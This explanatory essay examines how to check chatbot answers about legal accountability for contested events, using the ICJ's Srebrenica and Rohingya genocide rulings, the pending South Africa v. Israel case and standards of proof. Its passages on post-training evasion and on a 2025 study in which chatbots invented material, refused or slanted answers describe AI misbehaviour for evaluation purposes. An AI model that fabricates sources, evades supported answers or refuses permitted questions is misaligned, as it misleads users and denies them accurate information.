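# Judging whether a language model's answers about legal accountability and contested events can be trusted

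## What these questions ask, and what "trustworthy" means for an answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, predicting what is likely to come next. Many people now look things up using chatbots built on these models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Some ask whether a state committed genocide, who carried out a massacre, or whether a court has convicted a named general. A legal accountability question asks whether a state, organisation or person is legally responsible for an act, or what a court or inquiry has found about it. Such questions often concern a contested event, one whose facts, description or legal character people publicly dispute, whether or not the evidence leaves real doubt.

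According to *When chatbots become 'answer engines'* (Mehmeti, 2026), people now ask chatbots what happened in Srebrenica and whether Crimea belongs to Ukraine or Russia. Even a two-sentence answer can contain several kinds of claim, and each kind needs its own check.

### Four kinds of claim in one answer

Srebrenica is a town in eastern Bosnia that Bosnian Serb forces captured in July 1995, during the wars that followed the break-up of Yugoslavia. Bosnia and Herzegovina sued Serbia at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, and the court ruled in February 2007. Its press release, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), has an example of every kind of claim that an answer about Srebrenica is likely to contain.

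| Kind of claim | Srebrenica |
|---|---|
| What happened | More than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men died in killings that followed the fall of the town |
| Who did it | The army of the Republika Srpska, the self-proclaimed Bosnian Serb republic |
| How the law classifies it | Genocide, because the army's Main Staff intended to destroy part of a protected group |
| What a named body has decided | The ICJ found that Serbia did not commit the genocide (13 votes to 2) but broke its duty to prevent it (12 votes to 3) |

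An answer can get one row right and the next one wrong. For instance, the number of dead does not settle how killings are classified in law. The court found overwhelming evidence of massive killings across Bosnia, but it was not convinced that the killers outside Srebrenica intended to destroy the Bosnian Muslims as a group. The judges added that those killings might be war crimes or crimes against humanity, but said they had no power to decide that because the case rested only on the Genocide Convention. A chatbot that says "the court cleared the perpetrators of the other killings" is reporting a decision the court never made.

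The question of who did it also has a factual half and a legal half. Bosnian Serb soldiers did the killing. Whether their acts count in law as Serbia's acts depends on rules of attribution, and here the court found that the perpetrators were not organs of the Serbian state, and that nobody had shown that they acted on its instructions, under its direction or under its effective control. The same judges accepted that Belgrade had given the Republika Srpska considerable military and financial support, and that the killers had drawn on resources that came from this general policy of aid. They still rejected complicity, by 11 votes to 4, since the evidence did not conclusively show that Belgrade supplied aid in full awareness that the recipients would use it to commit genocide. "Serbia backed the army that did it" and "the court did not hold Serbia responsible for committing it" are therefore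 both accurate, and an answer that keeps only one of them misleads. (How strong the evidence must be before a body may make such a finding, its standard of proof, is a separate matter.)

### A state's responsibility and a person's guilt

UN News (2024) notes that people often confuse the International Court of Justice (ICJ) with the International Criminal Court (ICC), which also sits in The Hague. The ICJ hears cases between countries, while the ICC tries individuals. *How does the International Court of Justice differ from the International Criminal*, an explainer in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, compares an ICJ case to a civil suit, except that both states must have consented to the court's jurisdiction. States often consent in advance through a clause in a treaty, such as the one in the Genocide Convention. The ICC's booklet for the public explains that every state has a duty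 to prosecute those responsible for international crimes, and that the ICC can step in only where a state is unable or unwilling to do so genuinely.

State and individual responsibility differ in nature as well as in which courts rule on them. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), its longer account of the Srebrenica ruling, describes a state's obligations under the Genocide Convention as "not of a criminal nature" and distinct from the criminal liability of individuals. A state can be responsible for genocide even if no court has convicted anyone of it, and a conviction for genocide does not by itself make any state responsible.

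A case from November 2026 shows how easily writers confuse state responsibility with criminal guilt. On 19 November the ICJ ruled, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2017. According to the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026), this was the first time the court had held a state responsible for committing genocide, and the judgment does not establish the criminal guilt of individual commanders. The next day the Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar dismisses the U.N. court's ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide* (2026) opened by saying the court had found the country "guilty". CNA's *Myanmar won't comply with 'inappropriate' parts of genocide ruling* refers to a "guilty verdict" but also correctly explains that the ruling concerned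 state rather than individual responsibility. The UN's own news service used similar language in 2007, when it wrote that the ICJ had "acquitted" Serbia of committing genocide and found it "guilty" of failing to prevent it (UN News, 2007).

Calling a state "guilty" is loose wording that a marker might penalise only slightly, but calling a person guilty would be a grave error. That error is easy to make about the Myanmar judgment. AFP's *'Fuelling hatred': Myanmar genocide ruling spotlights general turned president* (2026) reports that the judges repeatedly named Min Aung Hlaing, who commanded the army in 2017 and is now president, but that their findings concerned the state. His own legal position is a matter for the ICC. Head Topics' *Myanmar's Min Aung Hlaing says junta will not fully comply* reports that ICC prosecutors asked for a warrant against him in late 2024, over alleged crimes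 against humanity, and that the judges had announced no decision by 26 November 2026. The sentence "The UN's top court found Min Aung Hlaing guilty of genocide" therefore describes the wrong kind of responsibility and reports a verdict that no court has given.

Myanmar's government rejects the judgment. It maintains that its forces were fighting insurgents, and its spokeswoman called the decision unfair and pointed to the six dissenting votes. An answer should report that position, but a dispute over whether the judges were right doesn't change the fact that they ruled. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) describes the ruling as final and closed to appeal.

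### Reporting the law, predicting it and having an opinion about it

South Africa has a case before the same court alleging that Israel has violated the Genocide Convention in Gaza, and Israel denies committing genocide. "The ICJ has not yet ruled on the merits" is a report of the law, and it is correct as of November 2026. The judges have ordered provisional measures, which are interim orders, and Israel's last written pleading is due on 22 May 2029 under the current timetable. "The court will probably find for South Africa" is a prediction, as is its opposite. Until the court decides, "Israel's conduct is genocide" and "Israel's conduct is not genocide" are both legal opinions. A chatbot may offer any of these if the user asks, provided the answer makes clear which one it is.

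The court made no finding about Israel in the Myanmar judgment, but the judgment's relevance to the Gaza case makes it easy to slip from reporting what the court decided to predicting how the Gaza case will end. The judges kept the existing test, under which a court can infer genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct only if that is the only reasonable inference. They also explained that such intent can exist alongside other aims, so a military objective does not by itself rule it out. The Mail & Guardian considers this directly relevant to the Gaza case, and Human Rights Watch expects a profound effect on pending cases.

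Government declarations also belong with opinions, however much political weight they carry. Regan's *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority* mentions that the United States and Canada had declared the atrocities against the Rohingya to be genocide before the ICJ ruled. An answer from early 2026 could accurately have reported those declarations, but it would have been wrong to use them as proof that genocide "had been legally established."

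### How a chatbot produces its answer

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, including news reports, court documents, encyclopaedias, campaign material and forum posts. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next fragment of that text well. The trained model stores statistical associations, rather than a set of judgments that someone could look up and check. These associations are strong where many documents agree in their wording and weak where a fact appears once in a long ruling.

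In post-training, which comes next, developers train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. This shapes how it answers, hedges and refuses. Two models that learned from similar text can therefore respond differently to a sensitive question, and one may lean towards evasion, which means withholding an answer that the evidence and the model's own knowledge would support, or making it vague.

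Many products add retrieval, in which the system searches for documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Without retrieval, the model has only its training text, which often ends many months before the user asks the question.

The Myanmar case shows that the correct answer can depend on the date. On 4 November 2026, AFP's *Top UN court to rule Nov 19 on Myanmar's Rohingya genocide case* (2026) reported when the judgment would come. The correct answer to "Has the ICJ ever held a state responsible for committing genocide?" was no until 19 November and yes by that evening. A model that does not search, and whose training text stops earlier in the year, will probably still answer no, since nineteen years of accurate writing about the Serbia case support that answer. A model that searches can find the new judgment, but it may also pick up the word "guilty".

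When asked how it knows that some rule is customary international law, a chatbot can correctly describe the lawyer's method, which is to examine what states do and then ask whether they do it out of a sense of legal obligation. But unless the chatbot has retrieved and worked through the evidence, it hasn't applied that method, and its conclusion is a prediction of what text usually follows such a question, even if it is worded as a report. Users can easily mistake the prediction for the law itself, especially because the answer is often right and people get out of the habit of checking.

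Customary international law depends on the practice and views of states, but states publish their formal legal positions less often than campaigning organisations and scholars write about human rights law. A model that follows the volume of text may give those organisations and scholars more weight than a court would. Governments that notice this have a reason to put large amounts of favourable text online. If enough officials, students and journalists repeat what chatbots produce, their answers could start to influence what people believe the rule to be.

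### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, distinguishes trust, which is a response, from trustworthiness, which people have to judge before they respond. The place to start is therefore whether a chatbot's answers are trustworthy, rather than whether the public trusts chatbots. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a case study of her work from the United Kingdom's assessment of university research, gives her criteria for trustworthiness as "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters", and adds that people have to judge case by case, on evidence.

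A chatbot's answer is competent if its claims of each kind are correct. Honesty is harder to apply, because in people it involves intention, and whether a program has intentions is disputed. A reader can still check for outward signs of dishonesty, such as whether the answer cites made-up sources, presents a prediction as a ruling, or presents a matter as doubtful when the evidence leaves no doubt. Reliability means that the quality of the answers holds when the user rewords the question, asks it again next week, or asks about a different accused country. An answer can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, a correct statement about Serbia with a made-up citation is competent but fails on honesty.

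Some philosophers object to applying the word "trust" to AI at all. According to Ferrario (2025), a debate going back to Annette Baier's 1986 work has converged on the idea that trust is reliance plus some extra factor. Viehoff (2023) lists the main candidates: good will, a moral or normative expectation, or the anticipation that the other party will be responsive. On this view, people rely on a shelf but trust a friend, and a chatbot is much more like the shelf. Justice Everywhere's *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* gives the example of a hospital that would not be trustworthy, even if its care were perfect, because its staff are indifferent to the trust that patients place in them.

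Not everyone accepts this. Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* describes the view that people can only rely on AI systems, because the systems cannot bear responsibility, alongside accounts that do permit trust in them. It also describes a proposal that a person and a program together form one extended agent, with the person taking responsibility. The Prindle Institute's *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?* draws on the philosopher Thi Nguyen's idea that trusting an object means adopting an "unquestioning attitude" towards it, as people do with an alarm clock until it fails. Baron claims that people can appropriately trust a system whose workings nobody can explain, given a sound inductive basis. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends this claim against Fan's reply that the opacity disqualifies the system.

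Judging an answer does not require settling this, because on either view a user still has to decide whether to rely on it. For that decision, a trustworthy answer is one that a careful person has good grounds to rely on. The objection does matter for blame. If a chatbot falsely states that a court convicted someone, the program cannot be held responsible, so the complaint has to go to the company that offers the chatbot or to the person who published the claim. The unquestioning attitude that Nguyen describes may be how people use chatbots, but it is the wrong attitude to take toward answers about contested events.

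### What a verdict covers

Baron's inductive basis is a track record, and each chatbot has its own. In 2025 Mehmeti led a team at Action for Democratic Society/Hibrid.info that put 100 standard prompts about Kosovo, the Western Balkans and other territorial disputes to ChatGPT, the Chinese DeepSeek Chat and the Russian Alice. Each prompt went into a fresh chat so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The researchers checked the answers for factual accuracy, compared their wording and interviewed experts to help verify and interpret the results. Most answers were broadly accurate, but the three chatbots differed enough that an average would have misdescribed each of them. ChatGPT and DeepSeek did best, though both made errors and invented some material. Alice refused most often, strayed from the subject more and showed the most ideological slant.

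The team also asked three sensitive questions from six Western Balkan countries. ChatGPT and DeepSeek stayed fairly stable across countries. Alice answered in Russian in some countries, refused in others and sometimes mixed languages within a single reply. The test used only English prompts, and three questions are too few for precise measurement, but the results do show that a finding from one country may not hold in another.

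So a usable verdict has to be narrow, such as "this version of the model, with search switched on, answered English questions about ICJ genocide judgments correctly in December 2026." Such a verdict is weak evidence about questions in Serbian or questions about the criminal liability of named officers. It may no longer hold after the company replaces the model behind the same product name or a court issues a new ruling. Mehmeti's own results describe the systems of 2025. They also depend on what her team counted as accurate, and on a question such as whether Kosovo is an independent state, choosing the correct answer means taking a side in the dispute.

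## Establishing what is known, by whom, and to what standard of proof

Mehmeti's team had to decide what a correct answer about Kosovo would contain before it could mark one. Anyone checking a chatbot should do the same before reading its answer, because a fluent answer influences what they search for next. Someone who has just read that "the UN found Myanmar guilty of genocide in 2018" will look for a UN report from 2018, find one and feel reassured, although the investigators who wrote it had no power to find anyone guilty.

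The checker writes a dated, sourced reference answer that states what is established and what is open, then marks the model's answer against it. Half a page is usually enough for the reference answer. The checker splits the question into the four kinds of claim (what happened, who did it, how the law classifies it, what a named body has decided). For each kind, they note which body made the strongest finding, when, in which paragraph and to what standard of proof. They also record what that body rejected or left undecided, the accused party's position, and the next date when the answer might change.

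### Standards of proof

| Standard | Who applies it | Wording that reports it accurately |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | UN inquiries; ICC judges deciding on an arrest warrant | "UN investigators concluded"; "judges issued a warrant over alleged crimes" |
| Substantial grounds to believe | ICC judges deciding whether a case goes to trial | "judges confirmed the charges" |
| Balance of probabilities | Civil courts in many countries; some public inquiries | "found it more likely than not" |
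| Beyond reasonable doubt | The ICC at trial; many national criminal courts | "convicted" |
| Fully conclusive evidence | The ICJ, when a state stands accused of genocide | "held the state responsible" |

UN inquiries use "reasonable grounds" as their standard of proof, which is met when reliable and consistent information would lead a careful person to believe that an event happened. They cannot compel witnesses, and the government under investigation often refuses to take part. The standard suits the inquiries' main purpose of establishing whether someone should investigate further or bring a case.

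The International Criminal Court (ICC) requires stronger proof as a case moves forward. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the court, judges need "reasonable grounds to believe" that a person committed a crime to issue a warrant (Article 58), "substantial grounds" to send the case to trial (Article 61), and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict (Article 66). In March 2009, judges issued a warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, but left out genocide because genocidal intent was not the only reasonable conclusion from the prosecutor's material. Appeals judges reversed that decision in 2010 because it required trial-level proof for a warrant, and a second warrant that July included genocide. A chatbot that writes "the ICC found al-Bashir responsible for genocide" is therefore wrong, because the judges found only reasonable grounds to believe he committed it.

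A finding on the balance of probabilities, the civil standard of proof, needs only to be more likely than not. Sir Robert Owen, the retired judge who led Britain's inquiry into the 2006 poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in London, used both this standard and the stricter criminal one in his report. He was "sure" that two named men had administered the poison, and he explained that this word marked the criminal standard. He also found, on the civil standard, that President Putin had "probably" approved the operation. Russia denies involvement. A model that leaves "probably" out of its summary presents the finding about Putin as if it met a higher standard of proof than it did.

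The ICJ applies two tests to claims of genocide, and language models' answers often treat them as one. Both appear in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the 2007 Srebrenica judgment. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) cites paragraphs 209, 297 and 373 of that judgment for the law and the Srebrenica finding. Paragraph 209 requires "fully conclusive" evidence. Paragraph 373 contains the test described earlier, that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference. Judges need such a test because governments seldom write down a plan to destroy a group, so intent usually has to be inferred from what soldiers and officials did.

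Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, separates three questions that public debate mixes up: the standard of proof, the rule of inference, and whether "intent" means purpose or mere knowledge. For example, the evidence that soldiers burned four hundred villages may be conclusive, but the inference of genocide still fails if the judge thinks they did it to drive the inhabitants out. Similarly, in *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the court found serious crimes by both sides but no genocidal intent, and dismissed both states' claims, as Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) recounts.

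Marko Milanovic, in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), considers the ICJ's "fully conclusive" standard indistinguishable in practice from the criminal standard. He thinks the court avoided the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" because people associate it with criminal trials. He also expects the same high standard to apply if a state is accused of war crimes or crimes against humanity.

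One judgment can apply several standards of proof. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the court required fully conclusive evidence for genocide, and proof "at a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation" for failures to prevent and punish it. A state's duty to investigate begins much earlier, once there are reasonable grounds to suspect a prohibited act. The statement "the court found reasonable grounds" could therefore be correct about the duty to investigate but seriously understate the main finding.

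### Finding the primary text

The International Court of Justice publishes its judgments online, but their titles are easy to confuse. *Bosnia v. Serbia*, *Croatia v. Serbia* and *The Gambia v. Myanmar* all have the official title "Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide", and the title of *South Africa v. Israel* adds only "in the Gaza Strip". Searching by the parties' names or the case's number on the court's General List (178 for *The Gambia v. Myanmar*) is safer. Even then, a search may return the 2022 judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, which was about preliminary objections and did not decide whether genocide had happened.

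A checker doesn't have to read all 646 numbered paragraphs of the International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). Its table of contents places the standard of proof at paragraph 80, the weight of UN reports at 97 to 120, genocidal intent at 373 to 468, and the formal decisions, with their votes, at 646. The judges' separate and dissenting opinions are also part of the record, and a checker should cite them as the views of those judges.

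Good secondary sources help with finding the right paragraph, but they disagree on details that matter for marking:

- Human Rights Watch dates the genocide finding to the "2016-2017" operations. The court's own statement, which Hanson (2026), in *World Court Finds Myanmar Violated Genocide Convention*, quotes, refers to the 2017 operations.
- WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026) reports a lawyer's explanation that the judgment binds every state that has ratified the Genocide Convention. Under Article 59 of the ICJ's Statute, a decision binds only the parties, here The Gambia and Myanmar. The eleven states that intervened are bound by the court's reading of the treaty provisions at issue.
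- The Los Angeles Times has the court saying that Myanmar's forces killed about 10,000 Rohingya. Aceris Law's account is more exact: the judges considered an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths supported by the evidence and did not fix a total.

A checker who copies any of these slips into the reference answer will mark correct answers wrong.

### The Rohingya case, date by date

Two of the standards in the table above applied to findings in the Rohingya case. UN investigators needed reasonable grounds for their findings, while the ICJ required fully conclusive evidence. In August 2017, insurgents from the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA) attacked at least 30 security posts in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar, and the army began what it called clearance operations the same day. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

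A UN fact-finding mission that reported in August and September 2018 concluded that it had enough information to warrant investigating and prosecuting senior generals, so that a competent court could determine their liability for genocide. Rappler's *World Court says it has jurisdiction, Myanmar genocide case to proceed* summarizes this less carefully, as a finding that the campaign "included 'genocidal acts'".

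The Gambia, backed by the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, filed its case against Myanmar on 11 November 2019. On 23 January 2020 the ICJ ordered provisional measures, telling Myanmar to protect the Rohingya and preserve evidence while the case went on. To make such an order, the judges consider whether the rights the applicant wants to protect are plausible and at urgent risk, without deciding whether the other side has broken the treaty. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Court Orders Myanmar to Protect Rohingya from Genocide* noted at the time that the final decision could take years.

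On 21 March 2022, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that the United States had determined that members of Myanmar's military committed genocide. Myanmar had no chance to answer this determination before a judge, and such determinations have no fixed public standard of proof.

In July 2022 the ICJ confirmed that it could hear the case, by fifteen votes to one according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. Judge Xue Hanqin of China dissented. *ICJ admits genocide case against Myanmar* reports her objection that The Gambia claimed no link with the alleged acts and was in effect bringing public-interest litigation. IIMM's *ICJ* records that the court heard the merits in January 2026, with three witnesses and an expert for The Gambia and one witness for Myanmar. The court gave judgment ten months later.

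| Date | What happened | Correct short answer to "Did Myanmar commit genocide?" |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | UN mission publishes its full report | No court has ruled. UN investigators want generals investigated and prosecuted for genocide. Myanmar denies it. |
| 11 November 2019 | The Gambia files its case | The Gambia alleges it before the ICJ, which has decided nothing yet. |
| 23 January 2020 | Provisional measures | Undecided. The ICJ has ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya in the meantime. |
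| 21 March 2022 | US determination | No court has ruled. The US government says that members of the military did. |
| 22 July 2022 | Ruling on jurisdiction | Undecided. The ICJ will hear the case. |
| 19 November 2026 | Judgment on the merits | Yes, in law. The ICJ held Myanmar responsible by nine votes to six. Myanmar rejects the ruling. |

The judgment concerns acts committed in 2017, and those acts did not become genocide only when the court ruled in 2026. Somebody who wrote in 2021 that Myanmar had committed genocide held an opinion that the court later shared, but it was false to write in 2021 that a court had established this, and the later judgment does not change that. Checkers marking an old answer should use the reference answer for the date it was written, and should distinguish between these two claims.

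### How the court reached its finding

The judges first identified the Rohingya of Myanmar as a protected ethnic group, and treated the 815,000 or so who lived in northern Rakhine before the operations as a substantial part of it on numbers alone. Of the acts listed in the Genocide Convention, they found killings, serious bodily or mental harm and measures to prevent births proved. The Gambia failed to prove its further allegation that Myanmar had deliberately inflicted living conditions calculated to destroy the group. The claim that Serbia had committed genocide had failed on attribution, but in this case nobody disputed that the conduct of Myanmar's own security forces counted as Myanmar's.

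The remaining question was intent. Akin lists what the majority weighed together: long-standing discrimination, hate speech sponsored by the military, earlier operations, forced displacement, the selection of Rohingya villages, their destruction and their resettlement by others, sexual violence, attacks on children, and the overall scale. Some of these are not genocidal acts in themselves, but the court used them as evidence of the purpose behind the acts that are.

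The court then considered Myanmar's argument that the evidence pointed to counter-insurgency, forcible displacement or collective punishment. President Iwasawa Yuji said that the execution of men and boys, the targeting of babies, the methodical burning of villages and the attacks on people in flight were "not consistent with an intent to conduct counterinsurgency operations", as WGCU quotes him. Regan quotes the court's view that the violence also "went well beyond what would be required to punish the population". An aim such as displacement could exist alongside genocidal intent, but it could not by itself explain the evidence as a whole.

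The court considered the UN mission's factual reports generally reliable because of the mission's methods and corroboration, even though the mission had worked to the lower standard of reasonable grounds. The judges gave no weight to outsiders' legal conclusions and drew their own. A reference answer can likewise take dates, places and numbers from a careful inquiry and attribute the legal label to that inquiry. The judges also drew inferences more freely where Myanmar controlled the evidence and had refused to cooperate, but they did not require Myanmar to disprove genocide.

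### The dissents and Myanmar's reply

Six judges voted against the finding of genocide. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide keyed to the paragraphs of the judgment and the joint dissent, they had no doubt that Myanmar's forces committed serious human rights violations. But they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of the conduct, so genocidal intent could not be the only one. Akin adds that they thought the majority had diluted the threshold by piling up contextual material. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, likewise writes that the judges agreed that genocidal intent need not be the only intent, but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. It is therefore false to say that the six judges cleared Myanmar, because they disputed only whether genocidal intent was proved.

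The margins also varied by finding. The same guide gives nine to six on failure to prevent genocide, eleven to four on failure to punish it, and fourteen to one on the missing legislation. The court rejected, by fourteen to one, The Gambia's claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. A model that reports every charge as proved by nine votes to six understates the majorities on punishment and legislation, and wrongly reports the incitement claim as proved.

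Legal scholars also disagree. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that the court's new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and will not necessarily strengthen the Convention's protections. Milanovic thinks much of the judgment restates established positions on the definition of genocide and on evidence. The court did say more than before about what it means to destroy a group. According to Aceris Law, destruction is not limited to members' death or physical injury, but the interpretation is still tied to the acts the Convention lists, so destroying cultural heritage alone does not qualify.

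Myanmar's spokeswoman replied the next day that the country had been "unjustly accused" and pointed to the dissents. Outlook India's *Myanmar Calls ICJ Genocide Ruling ‘Unfair’* observed that this was a complaint about the vote and did not address the facts. The ICJ decides by majority, so the complaint does not affect the ruling's legal force. Myanmar had contested the facts at the hearings, where its lead counsel, Christopher Staker, warned that when a party cites an NGO's report, "it cannot simply be assumed that the cited report necessarily supports that fact", according to Courthouse News. The same caution is useful when checking a chatbot's answers. Myanmar's explanation of the conduct had also changed over the years. Just Security noted before the hearings that Myanmar had first argued that the intent was to deport the Rohingya, and seemed ready to argue instead that it was counter-terrorism.

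A reference answer for December 2026 could read:

> Yes, in law Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya. On 19 November 2026 the ICJ held by nine votes to six, on "fully conclusive" evidence (paragraph 80), that the state did so in northern Rakhine during the 2017 operations (paragraph 646). The judgment is final. The court convicted no individual and rejected the separate claim of incitement. Six judges accepted that serious violations took place but thought genocidal intent was unproved. Myanmar maintains that it was fighting insurgents and calls the ruling unfair. Compensation is still to be decided, and Myanmar must report within two years.

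An answer to a casual user can be much shorter than the reference answer, which records everything the checker might need to mark a longer answer.

### An open case: South Africa v. Israel

South Africa's case against Israel is at roughly the stage The Gambia's had reached a few years before judgment. South Africa filed on 29 December 2023, after Israel had responded to the Hamas-led massacre of 7 October with a military campaign in Gaza. According to JNS's *World Court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya*, Israel rejected the allegations in a March 2026 filing, saying it was fighting Hamas and other terrorist groups. South Africa's reply is due on 22 November 2027 and Israel's rejoinder on 22 May 2029. Hearings and deliberation will follow, so a judgment before 2030 looks unlikely.

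In South Africa's case against Israel, the ICJ has ordered several sets of provisional measures, which The New Arab's *What Myanmar genocide ruling at ICJ means for Israel-Gaza case* correctly describes as "not a final determination that genocide had occurred". In the first order, in January 2024, the judges wrote that at least some of the rights South Africa wanted to protect were plausible. Many reports misstated this as a finding that genocide was plausible. Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time, corrected this in a BBC interview that April, explaining that the judges had decided that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide. Because so many articles repeat the error, a reference answer should state the correct reading explicitly.

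In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, through four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention, and that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference. The commission used the ICJ's wording on intent but applied the "reasonable grounds" standard of proof, and its conclusion is not a court judgment. Israel rejected the report as distorted and false. Separately, ICC judges issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, its former defence minister, over alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity, but not genocide.

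Experts disagree about whether Israel has committed genocide. Omer Bartov, a historian of the Holocaust and genocide at Brown University, concluded in July 2025 that it was doing so. The International Association of Genocide Scholars reached the same conclusion in a resolution that August, which passed with 86 per cent of the votes cast, though fewer than a third of members voted. The historians Norman Goda and Jeffrey Herf argued in the Washington Post that the charge was wrong. Noting what each expert was judging is more useful in a reference answer than counting names on each side. Some apply the Genocide Convention's definition and others a broader scholarly one, and some have ties to a party. Diana Buttu, who told The New Arab that the evidence of intent is "far clearer" against Israel than it was against Myanmar, is a lawyer and a former spokesperson for the Palestinian Authority. An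 answer that quotes her should mention that, just as it should mention when a source is a retired Israeli official.

Akin expects lawyers in the pending cases to study the new Myanmar judgment closely but does not think it is enough to predict how those cases will end. Milanovic points to an important factual difference, which is that most of the Rohingya victims were already in the power of Myanmar's soldiers, while most deaths in Gaza came from the hostilities themselves. He reports that under the judgment a killing need not break the laws of war to count as an act of genocide, but that compliance with those laws can still bear on intent. As of December 2026, the correct answer to "Has Israel committed genocide in Gaza?" is that the ICJ has not ruled, a UN commission concluded in 2025 that Israel had, Israel denies it, and experts disagree.

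### When a question counts as settled

Reference answers for Myanmar and Gaza differ because a court has ruled on Myanmar, while the Gaza case is still pending. But people still dispute the Myanmar ruling, and they also dispute many facts for which the evidence is overwhelming. A checker needs a way to decide which disputes should change the answer.

Philosophers of education have argued about almost the same problem, which is deciding which questions a teacher should present as open and which as having a known answer. In *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008), Michael Hand compares three criteria. On the behavioural criterion, a question is controversial if many people disagree about it. On the epistemic criterion, which Hand takes from Robert Dearden and defends, a question is controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it that are not contrary to reason. On the political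 criterion, which applies to moral questions, teachers should leave open those that the public values of a liberal democracy do not answer.

Hand objects that the behavioural criterion would make any belief controversial, however absurd, once enough people held it. The objection is especially strong for accountability questions, because a government can produce disagreement deliberately. Political leaders in Republika Srpska still deny that the Srebrenica killings were genocide. Their denial makes the question open under the behavioural criterion, but it is closed under the epistemic criterion because the ICJ and the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia examined the evidence under demanding standards and both found genocide. Presenting the denial and the courts' findings as equally credible would be false balance.

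Hand has critics. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, in *The Political Classroom* (2015), give more weight to whether a question is live in politics, for instance on ballots or before legislatures and courts, because students need practice in discussing what their society is deciding. Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith (2014) ask for flexibility instead of a single criterion. They favour "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher gives a view and the reasons for it while taking the alternatives seriously. Hand's approach is also difficult in practice because someone has to decide which views are contrary to reason, and that person may mistake their own side's opinion for what reason requires.

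The political criterion is poorly suited to this subject. It concerns moral questions within one liberal democracy, whereas a chatbot answers factual and legal questions from users in many countries, who cannot determine who burned a village by appealing to shared public values. Hess and McAvoy's concern is still a useful guide to presentation. When a question is politically disputed, the user needs to know what each side maintains, even if the evidence supports only one of them.

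The epistemic criterion works best when the checker applies it to each kind of claim separately. Even the dissenting judges had no doubt that Myanmar's forces committed serious violations against the Rohingya, so that claim is settled, as is what the ICJ decided. Whether the majority drew the right inference about intent is open in Dearden's sense, because six judges who had studied the whole record disagreed, and nobody can seriously call their view contrary to reason.

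Unlike the debate about teaching, law has a procedure for ending disputes even when reasonable people still disagree. The ICJ's judgments are final, and under its Statute the court can revise one only if a party discovers a decisive new fact. Myanmar's responsibility is therefore legally settled between the parties, while the quality of the reasoning remains open to argument. An answer of "yes, in law, though six judges dissented" covers both points and is close to what Warnick and Smith recommend for teachers.

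### Why not simply wait for the court?

A simpler rule would be for a chatbot to call something genocide only after a competent court has done so. Its advantages are that it is the same for every country, is easy to check, and keeps software companies from issuing verdicts on wars.

Courts are slow, however. The Rohingya waited nine years from the killings to the judgment, and a user who asked in 2019 needed a fuller answer than "the case is pending". Some events will never reach a court. No international court has ruled on whether the Ottoman Empire's destruction of its Armenian population from 1915 was genocide. Most historians of the subject say it was, and Turkey rejects the term. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted Nazi leaders of war crimes and crimes against humanity but not of genocide, which its charter did not list as a crime, so a chatbot that applied the rule strictly to that judgment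 would have to hesitate to call the Holocaust a genocide.

Courts are also selective. Robert Cryer, in *Prosecuting International Crimes* (2005), examines how international criminal law is applied to some suspects and crimes but not to comparable ones. His concern is the rule of law, which requires like cases to be treated alike. Jurisdiction also limits which cases the ICJ can decide. In May 2025 it removed Sudan's genocide case against the United Arab Emirates from its list because the UAE, on joining the Convention, had refused to accept the clause that gives the court jurisdiction. The judges did not decide whether the UAE was complicit in genocide in Darfur, which it denies. Myanmar is not a member of the ICC, so the prosecutor there has to rely on crimes that took place partly in neighbouring Bangladesh, such as deportation. The absence of an ICC genocide charge against Min Aung Hlaing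 is therefore little indication of how strong the evidence for one is.

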